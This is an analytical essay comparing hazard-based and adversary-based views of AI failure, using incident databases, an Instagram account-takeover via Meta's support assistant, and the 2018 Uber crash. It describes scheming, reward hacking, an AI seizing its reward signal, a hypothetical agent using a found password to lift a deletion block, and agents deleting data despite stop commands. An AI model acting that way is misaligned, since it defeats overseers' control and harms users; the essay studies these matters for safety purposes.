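# What the record of AI failures shows about hazard and adversary models of AI risk

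## The hazard model and the adversary model of AI failure

Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems range from wrong chatbot answers to deaths on the road. Researchers who study these failures borrow much of their thinking from two older fields, system safety and computer security. System safety engineers deal with accidents in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. They look for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, even if nobody intends it. Computer security specialists assume that an intelligent attacker is searching for the flaw they missed. Some AI researchers now extend that assumption to the AI system itself, and plan for the case in which a capable system works against its overseers, meaning the people and systems that watch, correct or stop it.

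The labels "hazard-centric" and "adversary-centric" describe these approaches, but few people apply them to themselves, and many draw on both. The difference still matters because it determines whether effort goes mainly into testing, clearer displays and better staffing, or into monitoring, access limits and the search for deception. It is therefore useful to know which approach past failures support, and whether they reveal much about AI systems not yet built.

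### Accidents without an enemy

Safety engineers usually call a system safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. This definition does not depend on intent. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes it as the baseline from which talk of "AI safety" has since spread to cover injustice, mental wellbeing and human extinction. For a long time engineers also had a simple model of how harm happens, in which a part breaks, its failure breaks another part, and the chain ends in a loss. They tried to prevent this with stronger parts, spare parts and barriers between parts.

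The sociologist Charles Perrow broke with that view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. His *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow blames a combination of interactive complexity (parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee) and tight coupling (trouble spreads before anyone can step in). A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher. Perrow calls accidents like Three Mile Island "normal", though they are rare, because a system with both properties will eventually have one, however hard its staff try.

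Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, shares Perrow's interest in interactions but rejects his fatalism. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. Engineers state the constraints a system must keep, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and then ask what enforces them. A controller, human or software, acts on its picture of the process and updates it from feedback. If the picture is wrong, the controller can cause a disaster even when every part works as designed. This account fits software well, because software seldom breaks. Instead, it does what its developers specified in a situation where that turns out to be unsafe. Leveson also counts management among the controls, including whether anyone listens to reports of trouble.

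### Assuming an opponent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a simple example to show that an opponent changes the problem in kind. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will normally differ. But if an attacker, Eve, changes the message and computes a new checksum to match, Bob notices nothing. Adding more checksums would not help, because Eve could recompute those too. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

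The habit of looking for an adversary is called the "security mindset". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with ant farms, which came with a card for the buyer's address so that the company could mail the ants. A friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you told it to. Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure constantly. One of them, Pat Cahalan, offered a better distinction, which was that engineers mostly consider failures that nobody intends, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security professionals consider people who exploit the system on purpose.

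Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, applied this to AI. MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) gives a numerical example. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has only about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being among them. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without trouble, but someone who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon.

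The dialogue then attributes the program's defeat to the search and treats the malice behind it as incidental. Any process that selects strongly for an outcome can reach states that chance never would. This matters for AI because developers build AI systems by such selection, and a capable system may itself search widely for whatever scores best. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI, gives the example of AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed this theoretical agent to maximise a reward signal, and he imagined that its makers would control the signal and train the agent with it. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal from them, which it would do without malfunctioning.

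Two working habits follow. One is to remove assumptions instead of defending them. A merely cautious programmer hides the file of passwords; a better one stores only scrambled versions from which nobody can recover the passwords, so that a thief gains little by reading the file. The equivalent for AI, in the dialogue, is a system that stops and waits for approval once it has improved by more than a set amount, so that nobody's safety depends on guessing how fast it will improve. The other habit is to take small anomalies seriously, because a clever attacker can stack them. (NASA does something similar with no attacker in sight. Its engineers will not accept a space probe that crashes only when the planets line up.)

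The Arbital article notes a limit to the analogy with security. A bank cannot choose its burglars' aims, but developers have a say in what their system pursues, so their first line of defence is to avoid building an adversary. A commenter on the page raised a harder objection. The commenter thought it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something will maximise it well, but much more speculative to assume that training a system for one goal will yield a system that pursues another and behaves like an enemy. In the commenter's view, the article asserts this second assumption without defending it. The reply was that evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures with quite different aims. This single, distant precedent makes the worry coherent, but it cannot show how often AI training goes the same way.

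### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found room for both models in one scheme. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks by the measures that would reduce them, which largely comes down to which actor, if any, has bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly a system that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical work.)

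| Risk area | What happens | Main driver of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes out of dealings among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

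Shah and colleagues stress that the areas overlap. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. They do not address the two areas in the bottom half of their table, structural risks and mistakes. Structural risks mostly need new norms and institutions, which a developer cannot supply. They set mistakes aside because, where there is no adversary, testing, gradual release and other standard safety practices already make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect the same practices to work for AI. Their subject is harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity, and they never claimed that adversarial failures were the most common kind, so a long list of ordinary AI mistakes does not contradict them.

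The word "knowingly" in the second row has a broad meaning. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies anywhere in the system or its training, even if the system could never put it into words. So their examples of misalignment begin with lending software that is biased against minority applicants. The bias is a real fault, but the word "adversary" hardly fits the software. It fits much better at the other extreme of the category, where a system deceives its developers to reach a long-term goal it knows they do not share.

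### One deletion, several explanations

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction between them. In a hypothetical case, a company assigns an agent to cut its storage bill, and overnight the agent deletes nine years of customer records.

Perhaps the system's developers had trained it on practice databases in which any file untouched for a year was rubbish, but this company needed its old files. That would be distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it meets in use. Or perhaps the company measured success in gigabytes freed, and deleting records improved the system's score. That would be reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Shah and colleagues discuss it under the broader name "specification gaming" and describe it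 as very common.

A departing employee might have told the agent to delete the records. That would be misuse, because a person would have used a working system to do harm. Misalignment usually means that the system pursued something its developers or users did not intend, and reward hacking is often a mild form of it. The most serious form is scheming, in which a system hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later or elsewhere. Here, for example, the agent might have been secretly copying files to an outside server, and the deleted records might have included the evidence. As of April 2025, Shah and colleagues had seen trained systems pick up unintended goals, but not yet the kind of long-term goals that scheming requires.

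An investigator trained in system safety would start from a constraint, such as that no process may delete live records without a tested backup, and ask what should have enforced it. They would ask why a cost-cutting tool had permission to delete anything, whether the folder names misled it about which files were spare, who was on duty, and whether an alert would have reached that person in time. An investigator from computer security would first cut off the agent's access and secure copies of the logs, because the logs might be false. They would then investigate motive and method by asking whether anyone planted instructions in a document the agent read, whether the deletion removed anything besides customer records, and whether the agent would have done the same with someone watching. The safety investigator would treat the agent's own explanation as a useful clue, while the security investigator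 would consider that it might be a lie.

Both models support some of the same repairs, beginning with a change to the permission to delete. Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to hold against an adversary should also be sufficient against mistakes. That is often right, but every defence is also another part that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

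### Intent and opposition

Arguments over real cases tend not to separate whether anyone intended the harm, who intended it, and whether the system acted against its overseers. The departing employee intended harm, and the agent merely carried out an instruction. In a second version, nobody intends harm, but the company has blocked all deletions, and the agent, to finish its job, lifts the block with an administrator's password it found in a stray file. The agent has still acted against its overseers, because it removed a restriction they had placed on it. If a mislabelled folder caused the deletion, nobody intended harm and the agent did not act against its overseers.

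Published definitions do not settle how to classify the password case. Lin and colleagues divide the field by whether a malicious actor is involved, so they put misaligned objectives under safety, alongside software bugs. Shah and colleagues would probably call the same behaviour misalignment and treat the AI as the adversary. The two groups could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the case involved an adversary. The question about overseers is the easiest of the three to answer, because an investigator can often establish from the logs that a system got round a restriction, gave a false account of its actions or switched off its monitoring, without deciding whether software has intentions.

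The public record of AI failures can show whether the harms so far come mainly from hazards, and how often systems have acted against the people overseeing them. It may also be evidence about later, more capable systems, though this is much less certain. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, which would let developers learn from each generation of systems before the next. They also hold that preparation for severe harm has to begin before there is clear evidence of the danger. A system too weak to deceive its overseers will leave no record of successful deception, whatever goals it was pursuing.

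## What the public incident databases count

Most of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from three incident databases, which all rely mainly on news reports. A harm usually enters the count only if a journalist hears of it and an editor or a program then recognises that AI played a part. The people who label the incidents mostly want to know who was harmed and how. Few set out to ask whether a system had worked against its overseers, so any answer has to come from labels made for other purposes.

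### Three collections of news reports

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) gives aviation as the model. The aviation industry archives and studies its accidents, whereas AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the database, and editors review them, group those about the same event and give the event a number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,600.

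AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is also crowdsourced, and it covers public controversies as well as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports by event. Its "hazards" are events that could plausibly have led to harm, which is not what safety engineers mean by the word. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions of an AI incident also differ on whether they include harm that never happened.

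Editors' choices also shape the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton read the local press and worked backwards through older stories that had received little attention abroad. The database now has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, largely because Atherton searched for them. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

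Each event also counts once, whatever its size. In Incident 1477, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask the puppy's owners for a vet's fee. In Incident 1492, a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school reportedly involved an AI targeting system.

### How the MIT tracker labels incidents

The AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative introduces in *How is AI harming us?*, applies one set of labels to 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how a language model assigns the labels. The model first reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them and chooses labels for cause and type of risk. It then rates the severity of the harm using only a structured list, because commentary in the original reports had caused it to make errors.

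Three of the labels deal with cause. "Entity" records whether the risk came mainly from a human, an AI system or something else. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the harm arose before or after the system went into use. A fourth label puts the incident in one of seven risk domains, which divide into 24 subdomains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* classes the domains as a taxonomy of harms, in contrast to the causal labels, but the domains mix harms such as "discrimination and toxicity" with causes such as "malicious actors and misuse".

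The MIT AI Risk Initiative currently reports that about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2% arose before deployment. The largest domain is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. AI system safety failures are the second largest. An earlier version, the *Risk Classification Overview*, classified 51% of incidents as intentional and placed 35% under malicious actors and 22% under system safety. Fraud and related schemes accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents under malicious actors. Among incidents from 2025, the malicious share was 57%.

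The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans, while the share attributed to poor capability or robustness fell. That fall may reflect the growth of deepfakes rather than more reliable AI systems. Tools that generate video, voices and images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and a rapid increase in deepfakes can lower every other category's share even if the number of incidents in those categories is growing.

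Evidence on the accuracy of the labels is limited. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the initiative asked two reviewers to label ten incidents independently and then agree on the right answers. It compared those answers with the labels given by eight language models. On the causal labels, every model agreed with the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had at first agreed with each other. Severity was harder to label, and the reviewers' own agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The results are encouraging, but the test was so small that changing a single answer could move some scores by ten percentage points.

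### Whose intention?

An "intentional" incident could involve a scammer using a voice-cloning tool or an AI system acting on its own plan. Combining the intent label with the entity label should distinguish the two. The AI Incident Database publishes totals for an older set of 988 incidents, labelled with the same MIT categories. The entity label is "AI" for 699 incidents, "human" for 281 and "other" for 8. The intent label is "intentional" for 416, "unintentional" for 560 and "other" for 12.

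These totals imply that at least 127 incidents, or about 13% of the set, carry both the "AI" and "intentional" labels. Even if all 289 incidents without the "AI" label were intentional, 127 intentional incidents would remain.

The subdomain totals show that most of these 127 incidents were not cases of a machine meaning to do harm. A system that schemed against its developers would belong in subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Domain 7 contains 261 incidents, and 253 of those are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for 7.1, so at least 119 of the 127 must be something else.

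The entity label is "AI" when harm arises from a system's own decisions or actions, including generating harmful content. The intent label covers cases where somebody deliberately programmed a system to deceive. A deepfake advertisement can therefore count as caused by AI, because a model made the video, and as intentional, because a fraudster wanted it made. The labels do not record whose intention it was. In most cases it was probably a person's, since malicious use alone accounts for 283 incidents in this set, equal to about two thirds of the intentional total.

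### A study of 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later cause. It combined all three collections to establish what the incidents were.

The count uses the databases as they stood in early September 2026. It includes events from the OECD monitor only if harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it. Records of the same event were merged, with a continuing episode and any later lawsuits counted as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two collections.

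Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, labelled every incident according to a written codebook and had to support each label with a quotation from the record. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The model's labels agreed with a human coder's at 0.92 on 100 incidents. A smaller model relabelled a tenth of the incidents and agreed with the first model's risk-type labels at 0.88 to 0.90. These scores are high, but they measure how consistently coders apply the same rules to the same news stories, so coders can agree on the wrong cause if a story reports it.

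Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 3,828 incidents (43%), and system safety failures for 13%. Allmendinger and colleagues then looked for incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found 1,901 with suitable filings before and after the event. They classed 796 of these as system failures.

The category behind that figure is broader than its name, so the figure does not show that four in ten AI incidents are plain malfunctions. The category combines subdomain 7.3 with false or misleading information (3.1) and attacks on AI systems (2.2), and an attack has a human adversary. Incidents in 3.1 can involve adversaries too. Under the codebook, a fabricated political video counts as malicious if a campaign or a state produced or spread it, but as 3.1 if it is a single fake and nobody has identified the culprit. Whether such a video counts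 as malice or as a system failure can therefore depend on whether a reporter found out who was behind it.

The 1,901 incidents are also an unusual selection. The researchers' search for company filings excludes incidents involving private companies, as well as the many scams with no identifiable company behind them. OpenAI, which is private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The table shows how much the mix depends on which incidents are included, even though all four rows use the same MIT domains.

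| Set of incidents | Number | Malicious actors and misuse | System safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, older set | 988 | 29% | 26% |
| MIT tracker, earlier version | about 1,200 | 35% | 22% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all incidents | 9,001 | 43% | 13% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, matched to filings | 1,901 | 8% | 30% |

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, ran an automated search over hundreds of millions of records, most of them news articles, and obtained 54,386 clusters of reports, each meant to represent one incident. About two thirds of the reports they used came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. Lack of capability or robustness was the most common subdomain, at 20%, followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 18%. Fraud, which dominates the malicious incidents in the MIT tracker, made up only 12%. Their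 total is probably too high, because in a test the software produced 476 clusters from 351 real incidents. Even so, their results suggest that the prominence of fraud elsewhere is partly due to the choice of sources.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how many incidents fall under 7.1, which the codebook defines as a system acting against its operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective. The share cannot be more than the 13% in the whole of domain 7, and it is probably far less. In its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative puts the overwhelming majority of domain 7 incidents under 7.3. The codebook also steers coders toward 7.3, because a separate rule assigns wrong actions to that category and lists "an agent deleting files" as one of its examples.

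### The Instagram takeovers of April 2026

Meta had deployed an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram to automate customer service, including the recovery of lost accounts. In April 2026, attackers began using it to take control of other people's Instagram accounts. The stolen accounts included those of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, as well as the former Obama White House account. Pro-Iranian messages appeared on some accounts, and others went up for sale.

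Allmendinger and colleagues use the case as a worked example. They date it to 17 April, when the harm began, while the AI Incident Database dates it to 31 May. They name Meta as the system's provider and deployer. The database's editors also list the attackers as deployers, but Allmendinger and colleagues reserve that term for whoever used the system under their own authority. They classify the victims as a group of people, the harm as economic and reputational, and its origin as people's interaction with the system, a category that covers exploitation by a user.

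The episode was coded as risk type 2.2, attacks on AI systems. The codebook's first rule for close calls puts deliberate harm by a person using AI in the malicious-actor domain, but a later rule assigns attacks on the AI system itself to 2.2. As a result, the 796 "system failures" include an episode that attackers planned and carried out.

The MIT causal labels would not settle the matter either. The attack clearly happened after deployment and was intentional, but a coder could reasonably choose either label for the entity: "human", because people devised the attack, or "AI", because the assistant handed over the accounts. Choosing "AI" would put the incident among those labelled both "AI" and "intentional", although the attackers had fooled the assistant.

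The takeovers required both the attackers and a weakness in how Meta had connected the assistant to its accounts. A safety engineer of Leveson's school would start with the constraint that people must prove an account is theirs before gaining control of it, and ask what enforced that constraint. According to the incident record, the attackers used the assistant to get past identity verification, so enforcement depended at least partly on the judgement of a language model that was talking to them. Meta could have let the assistant take the request and used a separate program, which no conversation could influence, to verify ownership. A security specialist would assume from the start that somebody would try to deceive the assistant, and would recommend much the same design. The record contains no evidence that the assistant was pursuing an aim of its own.

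In its next quarterly report to investors, dated 30 April, Meta added AI agents to its list of those that attackers might trick into disclosing information. It presented this as a risk and did not mention the takeovers.

### What never reaches the record

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. McGregor attributes the wider reluctance to share incidents to liability, since a victim's lawyers may obtain a frank internal account of the harm. Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, but McGregor thinks a public register of harms would be much harder politically because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

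Outsiders have to infer the causes of AI incidents from what becomes public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, all taken from the AIAAIC database, and traces many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. That fits the hazard model, which counts management among the controls on a system. But the researchers acknowledge that their data under-represented causes known only inside the organisations concerned. A reporter can find out that a company broke a privacy law far more easily than whether its engineers had seen the fault in testing.

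Other researchers have encountered the same weakness. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a ranking of security risks against 6,639 incidents, takes its cases of social harm from AIAAIC. These cases read like journalism, and the analysis treats counts based on them as weaker measurements than its counts of security problems. Companies' public explanations are not much more reliable. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and Rizinski (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined responses to incidents in 9,705 entries from the three collections. They had to separate measures that control a risk from institutional posturing or disputes over what happened, and such posturing or disputes were common.

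None of the collections records how much people use AI systems. The 148 new entries in Atherton's roundup include 18 about robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines in physical settings, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from these without knowing how far the machines travelled. Recent events are also likely to be missing. The date in the database fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, in cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates.

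The requirement of actual harm excludes evidence relevant to the adversary model. If a system tries and fails to disable its monitoring during a company's internal test, it may have harmed nobody, in which case the attempt doesn't count as an incident. This must partly explain why so few incidents date from before deployment. Researchers who worry about adversarial AI care most about such tests, because they want to find opposition before it does damage. The AI Incident Database does contain some cases from evaluations, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a separate catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions.

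When an agent's misbehaviour does enter the databases, the labels can hide important details. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) is a developer's account of moving a website to a new host with the help of a coding agent. The agent reportedly deleted the live database of another of the developer's projects, along with its backup snapshots, and the AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1424. In Incident 1542, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, despite commands to stop. Under the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, both incidents would probably be coded 7.3 because both involve an agent wrongly deleting things, even though only the second agent carried on after a person tried to stop it.

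The agent may have lost track of the command, which would be a fault of reliability, but a coder would have nowhere to record the difference. The codebook has one label for acts that nobody reviewed or could stop and another for acts that a person was monitoring and could have stopped, but none for acts that a person tried and failed to stop. In cases of misuse, coders can name the deployer, a user or a third party as responsible, but not the system itself.

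### How far the claim survives

For recorded harms, mislabelling alone could hardly overturn the claim that most AI failures are not the work of adversarial AI. Even if, implausibly, every case under system safety, misinformation, and privacy and security in the older set of 988 incidents involved a system working against its overseers, those cases would number 446, or 45% of the total. Among the 9,001 incidents, all system safety failures together are less than a third as common as malicious use by people.

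Roughly half of the incidents in the MIT tracker are intentional, so the record does not support only the hazard model. Fraudsters, propagandists and blackmailers look for weaknesses, just as a security specialist would expect. These cases support the habit of assuming an adversary, but the adversary in them is a person, so they give little reason to think the AI system is an adversary.

Missing cases are a more serious problem than mislabelled ones. Successful deception by an AI system would leave nothing for a journalist to report, and companies can keep quiet about attempts they catch. Many of the recorded incidents involve image generators, driver-assistance software and other systems that had little opportunity to oppose anyone. Agents with access to files, accounts and passwords have more opportunity, but Atherton's roundup puts only 11 of its 148 entries in the group that covers them,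 and several of those involve people using AI for hacking or fraud. The number might be small because agents rarely misbehave, because few were in use when the events occurred, or because their owners did not report misbehaviour. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to examine what agents did, including when no harm resulted.

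## Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018

News reports rarely explain why an AI system failed, but after a few accidents investigators have obtained the system's logs. One of these accidents killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At 9:58 p.m. she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 mph. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving, while an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

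The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found that Uber's record of the car's motion matched data from Volvo's recorders.

### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The logs show no sensor faults. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

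| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
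| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software used an object's previous positions and a "goal" typical of its class to predict its path. A vehicle's usual goal was to follow its lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to collect several positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, roughly at right angles to her real direction.

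The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limit for the software, 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called "action suppression". During the delay the software checked whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

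Uber had designed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed after the delay only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make a crash less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually.

Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up added to the problem caused by the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

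The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it, so she had already raised her eyes when the alert sounded. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

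### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own system for warning drivers about pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. In those tests, a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

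Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two to one in autumn 2017. Until then, one employee had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events. Uber merged the jobs after a new tablet made recording easier, and this allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, whom Uber had rewarded for her performance in late 2017.

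The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the driving environment and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

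This wording lists the operator's failure first, but other findings in the same report make it hard to separate her failure from Uber's. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the automation improves. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She still broke the rules deliberately by streaming a show, as the report acknowledges. But Uber relied mainly on her attention for protection in an emergency and had done little to check that she was attentive.

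### A hazard analysis of the car

Leveson's control theory of accidents comes with a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides into four steps. The NTSB did not use STPA, but its report contains enough detail to apply the steps to Uber's car.

The first step is to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main loss is death or injury, and Uber might add damage to property and the end of its test programme. In STPA a hazard must describe the whole system, for example "the car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects". Leveson and Thomas give "operator is distracted" as an example of a common mistake, because it describes a possible cause of a hazard.

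Inverting the hazard gives the first safety constraint, that the car must keep a safe distance. The second is that if the car fails to keep that distance, something must detect the danger and reduce the harm. Uber's design violated the second constraint before the trip began, because the software would not brake hard for a collision it could no longer prevent.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The software controls the brakes and steering and gets feedback from the sensors. The operator can override the software and gets feedback from the road, the tablet and the alerts. Uber's managers control the operator through training and rules and get feedback from the video. Arizona has authority over Uber, but it required no safety plan from companies that tested with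 a person in the car. The diagram would show two gaps in feedback. The operator was supposed to act during the one-second delay but received no signal that it had begun, and managers had hardly any information about whether operators were watching the road.

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. The method defines four ways, and the table gives an example of each for the software and the operator.

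| Problem with the action | Braking by the software | Takeover by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Does not brake for a person crossing ahead | Does not take over when the software ignores a person ahead |
| It is wrong for the situation, or in the wrong amount | Brakes hard for a false alarm with a car close behind, or too gently for a real danger | Swerves towards another road user |
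| It comes at the wrong time | Starts to brake when a crash is already unavoidable | Takes over too late to stop |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Releases the brakes while the person is still ahead | Hands back control while the danger remains |

Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms, but it made late braking more likely. The concern had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking was to blame. Because the table shows both dangers together, an analyst would have had to find a design that dealt with both.

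The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe action to scenarios that explain it. If the software fails to brake for someone crossing the road, one possible reason is that its picture of the road is wrong even though its sensors are working. The analyst would then ask how this could happen, and could arrive at the rule that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. For the operator, the scenario might be that the software had performed well for months and she had stopped expecting it to fail.

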